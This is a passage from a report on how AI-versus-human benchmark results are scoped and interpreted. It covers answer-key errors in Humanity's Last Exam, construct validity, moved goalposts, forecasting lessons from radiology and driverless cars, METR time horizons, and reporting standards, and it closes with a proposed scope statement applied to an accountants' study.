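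Errors in the answer key may leave little room for scores to rise above 74%. Phan and colleagues report a check in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions. In the largest review, *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba passed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

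Many of those revisions corrected only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues' results imply that about 26% of the text-only questions had a revised problem or answer, which can affect it. The revisions raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 7.85 points on the text-only questions overall (from 38.95% to 46.8%) and by 30.13 points on those with a revised problem or answer (from 20.03% to 50.16%). Since the overall gain should come only from those questions, their share of the text-only exam is about 7.85/30.13.

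A perfect solver that earned no marks on that 26% under the old key would score 74% on the original text-only exam. Opus 4.6 earned about 40% as many marks on those questions under the old key as under the new one. A perfect solver with the same proportion would score 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.4 = 84%. More errors among the 689 unsettled questions would lower the ceiling. Zhai and colleagues used AI models' answers to help find mistakes, so the new key may slightly favour their answers, although human experts made the final decisions. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% is probably much closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

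HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

### The debate over what benchmarks measure

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that benchmarks of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" lack it. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. They conclude that a dataset cannot represent an ability with no clear limits, because any dataset is finite and reflects the circumstances in which it was made. They accept that benchmarks are useful but object to presenting them as general.

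Exams for people also cover a limited set of tasks. A driving test uses only a few streets, but examiners can rely on it because people who drive well on those streets generally drive well on others. Lizka quotes Greg Burnham's reply that nobody can assume the same correlations in AI systems. Researchers can look for them, however, and Epoch AI found that scores rise together across fields, which is evidence that some exist. The objection is therefore strongest for benchmarks whose scores nobody has compared with performance on real work.

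*Measuring what Matters* (2025), an Oxford-led review of 445 language-model benchmarks, makes eight recommendations to developers. These include defining the ability they want to measure, choosing a representative set of tasks, preparing for leaked test questions, comparing models statistically, analysing errors, and justifying the claim that the benchmark measures the intended ability. That justification matters most once scores reach the ceiling, because readers need it to treat saturation as good evidence that AI has mastered a worthwhile ability and not just the benchmark's questions.

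Incentives make the problem worse. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies and lists misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the systemic flaws. Economists appear to be interested too, judging by the title of a working paper, *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026). An investor who can't judge a model directly may rely on its scores, which gives the developer a reason to tune the model to the benchmark. This tuning can raise the score much faster than it improves the model's ability at anything else.

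In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all these criticisms but defends benchmarks because they have been good at ranking models. The image benchmark ImageNet guided a decade of research. When researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of the same size, and retrained the main models on it, the models ranked in the same order. Their scores did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

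This is a good defence of using benchmarks to choose between models, but it does little to support claims of human-level performance. Nobody has shown that a human baseline keeps its place in the ranking when the dataset changes. In the translation and geometry tests, the human baseline went from level with the machine to ahead of it.

Hardt also warns that rankings are less stable for language models. Developers train them on different and often undisclosed material, so a weaker model may outrank a stronger one because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. When a leaderboard combines many tasks, adding new models can also change the order of the existing ones. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's rank on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third,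 while model B does the reverse, so A leads with 4 to B's 5. If two weak models then join and beat A, but not B, on the third task only, A's total rises to 6 and B takes the lead, though neither model has changed. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

### Moving the goalposts

People who are impressed by AI complain that whenever a system passes a test, critics decide that the test never mattered and produce a harder one. The history partly supports them. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE within about a year, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) followed once models had passed 90% on MMLU. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from below 10% in 2021 to above 90% three years later, as the benchmark's creator recalls in Scale AI's account of HLE.

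If developers always throw out the questions that AI can answer, and can still find enough that it gets wrong, AI will do badly on each new benchmark however capable it becomes. A low score on the newest benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI is below human level.

The University of Sydney article interprets low and high HLE scores inconsistently. Its headline describes AI as failing HLE, but the article attributes the rise to 38.3% to models getting better at that kind of question. A critic who discounts the higher score for that reason shouldn't count a low score against AI.

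Researchers can justify building harder tests without belittling the old ones, since they can't use a test to compare two models that both score 99% on it. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* suggests that this is a golden age for benchmarks. There is more to learn about more capable models, so benchmarks can yield more information even if they answer a smaller share of people's questions.

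To tell a moved goalpost from a fair request for more evidence, a reader can ask four questions:

1. What exactly was the claim, in the words used before the result came in?
2. Does the new demand fall within the target distribution of that claim?
3. Does the critic accept the old result for the tasks it covered?
4. What result would satisfy the critic, and could the people in the comparison achieve it?

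When scores on a benchmark reach the ceiling, a critic may demand a further test. The demand is fair if the test falls within the scope of the original claim, the critic accepts the old result, and some achievable result would settle the matter. If the test falls outside that scope, the critic has changed the standard. Checking the original claim also reveals when claimants have widened it after a good result.

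| Claim | New demand after a high score | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI can answer closed-ended expert questions | It must also run a research project | Moved goalpost |
| AI has human-level general intelligence | It must also run a research project | Fair, if the people compared can do it |
| AI reads as well as people | It must also cope with long, contradictory documents | Fair |
| AI reads as well as people | It must also have conscious experiences | Moved goalpost |

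*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), published when scores on the benchmark were still low, states that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". Someone who now asks for evidence of research ability before accepting that AGI has arrived is applying a limit that the paper set before scores rose.

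### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made the wider claim in a 2026 Nature essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Their critics say much of the essay's case rests on benchmark results and success in the Turing test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied in Nature with two colleagues. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that the essay confuses success on individual tasks with general intelligence and weakens the historical meaning of "AGI".

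The three critics cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. This appeal to history passes the test because the definition predates the current systems, and a claim of human-level general intelligence clearly covers unfamiliar environments. The critics also accept that the systems are powerful and useful.

The critics also argue that similar behaviour can come from different underlying processes. Pigeons, for example, have learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, without a human kind of understanding. The argument may well hold for language models, but no score could ever disprove it, so it fails the fourth question as an objection to a claim about performance. The critics also offer a version that researchers can test. When rating the reliability of news sources,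 models often reached the same verdicts as people but stayed confident where the evidence was thin and people held back. A later model could do better at holding back in such cases.

Critics play down AI's solutions to Erdős problems because some of those problems had remained open through obscurity rather than difficulty. This third argument is weaker now that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was not obscure. Their proof is still a result in one field, though, and does not settle how broad AI's abilities are.

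The critics also cite an economist's forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The forecast depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how broad the claim of "human-level intelligence" is. It would be easier to settle if the two sides agreed on a list of environments, a group of people to compare against and a pass mark before the next test.

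## Using a restricted result in a forecast

People who want to know what AI will be able to do in five years usually start from what it has just done on a test. This involves two inferences. One is from the tested tasks to the whole field, and the other is from today's score to a later score. Adding a date, t, to the gap formula separates them:

D(t) = c·D_S(t) + (1 − c)·D_E(t)

A test gives D_S for today. Anyone who wants D for 2030 needs both D_S and D_E for 2030, and today's score determines neither.

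Forecasters have made two opposite mistakes when using restricted results about AI. Suppose the translation company's system ties with freelancers on news, and a manager predicts that it will replace them by 2029. If it becomes better than any freelancer at news but still translates contracts badly, the manager was wrong to assume that progress on news would extend to the rest of the work. A second manager correctly points out that news is only 5% of the work, and concludes that the company can ignore AI for a decade. If the system learns to translate contracts next year, this manager underestimated how quickly it would improve.

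### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

The evidence behind Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists was narrow. Neural networks were rapidly getting better at recognising images, and Google published its results on eye photographs the year he made it. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

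Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes what image analysis leaves out. CheXNet, a 2017 model, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, but pneumonia is one finding on one type of scan. Most later products also look for a single finding, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and checking orders.

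If AI did all the reading, which takes 36% of radiologists' time, and the other work per scan stayed the same, each scan would need about 64% as much of a radiologist's time. Hospitals would still need as many radiologists as before if they ordered about 1.56 times as many scans (1/0.64). That increase is plausible, since Mousa reports that scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images that were quicker to read. The calculation is less reassuring for radiologists who work remotely and read images nearly all day.

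Older software for reading mammograms shows how a good test result can fail to carry over to clinics. In trials in the 1990s, radiologists read mammograms more accurately when software marked suspicious areas. By 2010, American clinics were using such software on about 74% of mammograms. But when researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from ordinary clinics, they found that the clinics that had adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

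Hinton's five-year forecast was too early even for image reading alone. In 2023, radiologists still did better than AI tools at identifying three common lung diseases on more than 2,000 chest X-rays (RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*). By December 2025, AI could match or beat radiologists on some chest X-ray findings, Klenske reports from a radiology conference. One speaker there still called fully autonomous reading "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". Hinton's ten-year forecast has therefore come partly true for images.

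The prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete hasn't come true. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). One Mayo radiologist helped develop an AI tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image (The Star, *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, 2025).

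The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would perform the diagnostic task, but his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on many things outside that expertise. The advice may have done some harm. The physician who wrote The New Republic's article knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and the United States now has a shortage of radiologists.

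### Early dates for driverless cars

In August 2012 Google announced that its self-driving test cars had covered more than 300,000 miles without an accident under computer control. The next month Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years.

The cars had a person at the wheel who could take over, so the record did not show what would have happened without one. Google also acknowledged that the cars had not yet mastered snow-covered roads and temporary construction signals. The mileage was too small to reveal much about fatal crashes, which American drivers have only about once every 100 million miles.

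Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Brin's date was therefore about three years too early for one suburban district, and too early by much more for most of the world. In 2026 Waymo still operates only in certain cities and has paused its freeway service.

AI researchers also became more cautious about driving. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers in the two recent surveys expected truck driving to be automated later than those surveyed in 2016 did, but expected their own job to be automated sooner.

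### Forecasts that were too low

More recently, most forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd also scored his own forecasts, two of which concerned FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark.

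| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

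Todd gives two main reasons for his low numbers. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also did not appreciate that, when progress multiplies scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

A score can't exceed 100%, so for a test near its ceiling it is better to extrapolate the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which have no upper limit. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% over the period its 2025 forecasts covered, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Multiplying them by 34 again gives a forecast of 96% for the end of 2026, which is close to what happened. But OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score to 24% near the start of the period, and starting from 24% instead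 gives a forecast of only 60%. Even with odds, the forecast depends on which trend the forecaster extends.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecast of 40% for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, but the median for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 20 points too low.

In January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, METR staff member Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her forecast above that to allow for a possible acceleration. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026)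 called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She found the model's results on individual tasks more persuasive. Of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. METR's November figure of about a human work week is well above her January median but well below 100 hours, so her correction may have gone too far.

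### Doubts about scope and the speed of progress

Todd's worst miss was giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. His estimate was low partly because he suspected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were also too cautious. A year before the Riemann proof, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

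The doubt was reasonable, since nobody could have worked out from a FrontierMath score how well AI would do on open problems. But it was about the level of D_E at the time, and it gave no indication of how fast D_E would change. The fact that a test leaves out most of mathematics does not imply that AI will be slow to learn the rest.

Sometimes the excluded tasks improve faster than the tested ones. The first olympiad test of AlphaGeometry used 30 problems and left out 20. AlphaGeometry2 improved on its predecessor by twice as many problems on the excluded 20 as on the original 30. There was more room for improvement on those 20, and the developers knew that the geometry language was one of the obstacles. Radiology was different, because getting better at reading images does not help a system explain a scan to a surgeon. A forecaster therefore has to ask what prevents AI from doing each excluded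 task and whether anyone is working on that obstacle.

### How wording sets the scope

A forecast question also has a target distribution, and rewording it can change the answer by decades. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about human-level AI in two ways. In both versions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt.

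| What machines can do "better and more cheaply than human workers" | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the surveyed researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

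Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, say they do not know why answers to the task and occupation questions differed. They suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have imagined adoption despite the instructions. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and picturing a surgeon at work may have reminded people of tasks they would otherwise have overlooked. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

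Another change in the question's wording doubled the forecast time. People asked to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave answers averaging 17 years away. Others were asked to give probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years.

The 2026 panel used a more detailed definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

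- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it the same chance by 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the chance of arrival reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional probabilities were 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in around 2057. This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't strictly combine.

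The panel's milestone leaves out physical work and a tenth of the other tasks. It should therefore be easier to reach than "every task", but the experts gave it a later date than researchers had given the harder milestone in 2023. The panel had different members from the 2023 group, and its definition set a higher standard of human performance. It also asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it appears. Readers can easily miss that last condition. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, which had misreported answers to another question about what panellists would agree on.

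The same people seem to have underestimated progress on a narrow question. They expected the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. This suggests that their long-range dates may also be too late, but only weakly, because the broad milestone depends on many tasks that METR doesn't measure.

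It is also hard to know whether to prefer experts' dates or superforecasters'. Superforecasters did worse than experts in Todd's comparison, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, in a tournament that covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

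### Equal multiples of a time horizon

METR's chart of time horizons uses a scale on which every doubling takes up the same space, which invites readers to treat every doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that idea on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. A simplified version of their model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

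Here p is an AI's chance of completing a task, α is the AI's ability, t is the time the task takes people, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, so each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian allow f to curve, so the difficulty added by each doubling can vary.

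They found that f is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes, so a small gain in ability could extend a system's horizon across most of that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the curved version predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The two versions nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the finding does little to change recent estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted ability, α, instead of time, the result almost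 matched METR's original chart, so that chart may be a better record of ability than of task length.

The data include tasks of up to about 30 hours, so forecasts about longer tasks are extrapolations. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would grow to 400 hours in a year. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the trend line stays straight over that range, and the increase from 40 to 400 hours could prove unusually easy or unusually hard.

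Cotra explains how an AI that reliably does 80-hour jobs might manage projects of any size. Many projects that take months consist of shorter jobs that a team can share out, much as an arithmetic test with a hundred questions is a hundred 30-second tasks. But she thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

These uncertainties carry over to any forecast that uses time horizons to predict when a broader milestone will be reached. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one such model, which originally used METR's horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Such a model has to assume how long a horizon the milestone requires, because forecasters can't infer that from the horizon data.

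### Three forecasts instead of one

A forecaster can keep the two inferences apart, and allow for slow adoption, by making three separate forecasts:

1. Forecast the tested score. Name the test and the date, choose a scale that suits the measure, and give a range that covers both the recent trend and the long-run one.
2. Forecast the remaining coverage. List the tasks that the test leaves out, with their share of the work, and estimate when AI will be able to do each of them.
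3. Forecast the delay to use. Allow for approval, insurance, cost and customers' habits, and consider whether cheaper work will increase demand.

The third forecast matters even if the first two are right. Mousa reports that American regulators demand much stronger evidence for radiology software that works without a physician, and that malpractice policies often cover only scans a physician has reviewed. According to a 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists used AI.

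Suppose the translation company wants to know whether AI will be doing most of its contract work by the end of 2029. It gives a 90% chance that AI will match freelancers on a test of clean, typed contracts. If that happens, it gives a 60% chance that AI will also cope with what the test left out, such as bad scans and questions for the client. If both happen, it gives a 50% chance that clients and insurers will accept the results in time. The overall probability is

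0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27%

Each later figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the company can multiply the figures. A manager may dismiss the freelancers too soon after seeing only the 90%, or wrongly conclude from the 27% alone that AI will stay bad at contracts.

A forecaster can expect rapid progress on tests and slow change in the economy without contradiction. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was far too low, but he was right that there would be no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. A survey of economists, AI company staff and other groups, which ended in February, found that most experts expected significant progress in AI without an economic transformation in the near term (InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026)). If the translation company writes down all three of its figures and the freelancers are still busy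 in 2030, it can check whether the AI failed the test, failed on the rest of the work, or could do the job but nobody used it.

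## Reporting a comparison so that its scope is visible

The people who ran a test could write down what it covered in a few minutes, but working it out from the outside can take a reader an afternoon. Several groups have published standards for what to report. Most are voluntary, and each covers only some of the details a reader needs.

### What existing standards require

The most directly relevant standard for comparing AI with people is the checklist for human baselines by Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), which is based on research into measurement theory and AI evaluation. It covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. They used it to review the 115 published baselines, most of which fell short.

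*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI companies' reports on chemical and biological tests of their models, has specific items on human baselines. A company that compares its model with people should state:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the company recruited them
- the conditions of the human test, such as the resources that participants could use
- the human results, and any differences between the people's test and the AI's

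A company without a human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical. It should also give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or the judgement of experts.

The item on differences is the most useful for judging scope. In Microsoft's 2025 study of medical diagnosis, the AI's headline score covered 304 cases and the physicians' covered 56. The paper disclosed this, but a list of differences would have put it beside the scores.

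Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for scientific papers that use machine learning. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a paper that claimed 97% accuracy in predicting hit songs. The result was worthless because of leakage, which roughly means testing a model on the data it learned from, or on very similar data. The article distinguishes such mistakes from errors of interpretation, in which the accuracy may be correct but the paper overstates where the model works. It cites a systematic review that found papers on clinical prediction models commonly called a model fit for clinical use without evidence that it worked outside the test conditions.

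REFORMS requires researchers to state their target distribution, which is the population or distribution that their claim is about. They also have to explain why they excluded any samples and describe settings in which they don't expect their findings to hold.

Medical guidelines are the strictest about exclusions. CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, includes a flow diagram that shows how many patients entered a trial, how many dropped out at each stage and how many the researchers analysed. The CONSORT-AI extension of 2020 adds that researchers should give their criteria for admitting input data as well as patients, and say how they handled poor or missing data. STARD-AI (2025) extends a similar guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, which also calls for a flow diagram. A diagram for Google's 2016 study of eye photographs would start with 9,963 photographs and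 end with 8,788, showing that 12% were left out because they were not fully gradable.

The same diagram would work for language models. For the June round of First Proof, it would show 40 planned runs, one run lost to a crash, and 39 graded proofs, of which 17 passed.

### Official guidance in 2026

NIST's draft guide AI 800-2, announced in January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. One of its practices is to report qualified claims. Princeton University researchers strongly supported that practice in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), but wanted the qualifications to cover reliability too. Across more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they had found that reliability improved much less than accuracy.

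The Princeton researchers also want a claim to specify whether the AI will work under human supervision or on its own. This is a sensible addition, because a system that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a bookkeeper but not to replace one.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The guide tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they begin, state the scope, acknowledge what they have excluded, and consider how much of the relevant work a benchmark covers. It also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour abilities that are easy for a machine to score.

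However, the guidance does not cover tests of professional-level expertise or the interpretation of results, so it does not address the step from "80% on these legal questions" to "as good as a lawyer".

NIST is inviting comments until February 22 on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft published on November 24 about measuring how much AI help improves people's performance. Researchers in particular fields are also writing their own guidance, such as Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues' *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026).

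Together, these standards cover most of what a reader needs to know about scope. But none of them appears to require a coverage figure beside the score, a second score that counts exclusions as failures, or a sentence stating the widest claim the data support. A developer could therefore follow them all and still publish a headline claim about a whole profession.

### A proposed scope statement

The form below combines the existing requirements with the three missing ones. It is this report's own, and no standards body has endorsed it.

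1. Target distribution: the types of task that the claim covers, and the weight of each.
2. Selection: who chose the tested tasks, how they chose them, and whether they had already seen AI attempt them.
3. Exclusions: how many tasks, inputs, runs and answers someone removed, with the reasons, for the AI and the people separately.
4. Coverage: the tested share of the target distribution, printed beside the score. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry.
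5. Results: the usual score, followed by the score with every exclusion counted as a failure.
6. Conditions: the time, tools, reference material, help and number of attempts that each side had.
7. People compared: how many there were, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what they earned.
8. Widest claim: one sentence that names the tasks and the people, and makes clear whether the AI worked alone.

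The fourth and fifth parts can fit on one line. The translation company could write, "Average rating 4.2 (4.0 with blank translations counted as failures); news is about 5% of translators' work."

If a system solves s of n tasks and someone removes x of the tasks it failed, the usual score is s/(n − x) and the stricter score is s/n. The stricter score can be unfair when an outage caused the missing runs, so the form includes both scores and the reasons for the exclusions.

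*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind Mercor's study of accountants, uses a reasonable compromise. It gives a score of zero to runs that fail because of the model and excludes runs that fail for reasons outside the model's control. Readers may disagree with this rule, but the paper states it and explains in an appendix how it affects the number of tasks covered.

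### The form filled in for the accountants' study

In Mercor's study, 12 accountants averaged about 37% on four month-end tasks and Claude Opus 5 scored 100%. The table's last column lists details missing from Barton's summary, which links to a full paper.

| Part | What the summary reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | Junior accountants' work in the headline; medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks in the text | How common such tasks are in the job |
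| Selection | Simplified versions of four tasks from APEX-Accounting, which experts wrote to defeat AI models | Why Mercor chose these four, and what it simplified |
| Exclusions | None mentioned | Whether there were any, on either side |
| Coverage | No figure | The share of an accountant's working time |
| Results | Claude: 100% on each of 20 attempts. Accountants: about 37% on average, ranging from 0% to about 90% | The number of human attempts, and how unfinished ones counted |
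| Conditions | Claude: under ten minutes per attempt. Accountants: usually 30 to 180 minutes, with no AI, colleagues or previous knowledge of the company | Any time limit, and the software that Claude worked in |
| People compared | 12 licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience on average | How Mercor found them and what it paid them |
| Widest claim | On these four simplified tasks, Claude Opus 5 working alone was more accurate than any of the 12 accountants working without AI or colleagues | Whether the result holds for the original tasks |

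The claim in the last row is narrower than Barton's conclusion, which covers medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks in general. That conclusion may well be right, but four tasks, all from the month-end close, are weak evidence for it.

The claim is about simplified tasks. Benchek and colleagues tested nine leading models on the 160 private tasks in APEX-Accounting, which also has 10 public ones. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. Claude Opus 5 was not among the nine, so simplification may not explain the whole difference between 56.4% and 100%. People would presumably find the original tasks harder too.

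Mercor also changed the purpose of the study. It had intended to measure how much AI help improved the accountants' work, but the models scored perfectly on their own, which left no room for improvement. Mercor therefore compared unassisted accountants with AI instead. Barton discloses this change, but it still belongs in a scope statement because the researchers had not designed the tasks to compare accountants with AI.

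The headline, "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants", goes too far in its first word as well as its last two. According to Barton, some cheaper models and some that anyone can download still score below the accountants' average. A headline with the right scope could read:

> Claude Beats 12 Accountants on Four Simplified Month-End Tasks

This has nine words, the same number as Barton's full title. An abstract has room for the conditions:

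> Twelve licensed accountants and the AI model Claude Opus 5 attempted simplified versions of four month-end tasks that experts had originally written to be hard for AI. The accountants, who worked without AI or colleagues, averaged about 37%. Claude scored 100% on all 20 attempts. The study did not test communication with clients or most other work accountants do.

The full statement, which is the table above with its gaps filled in, could go in an appendix, since readers would already know the main limits from the headline.

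### When the target distribution is unknown

The coverage figure that the form requires often doesn't exist, because nobody knows exactly what accountants, lawyers or translators do all day. A developer can still show how the conclusion depends on coverage.

Claude led the accountants by 63 points on the four tasks. The break-even formula gives the number of points by which it could trail on the rest of the job and still match them overall:

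| If work like the four tasks makes up | Claude could trail on everything else by |
|---|---|
| 10% of the job | 7 points |
| 25% of the job | 21 points |
| 50% of the job | 63 points |

An accounting firm could choose the row closest to its own work. The 63-point lead may not hold for ordinary month-end work. If the lead were half as large there, the figures in the second column would halve.

A developer who doesn't know how much of a profession's work the tasks cover can always make a narrower claim, such as "Claude outscored the accountants on these four tasks."

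Tasks that a test left out may still be hard for AI even if people find them easy. NIST estimated how hard each question in GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, was for 22 language models. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty ratings. The ratings may be wrong, but developers should test a sample of the excluded tasks before describing them as easy for AI.

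### Caveats that nobody reads

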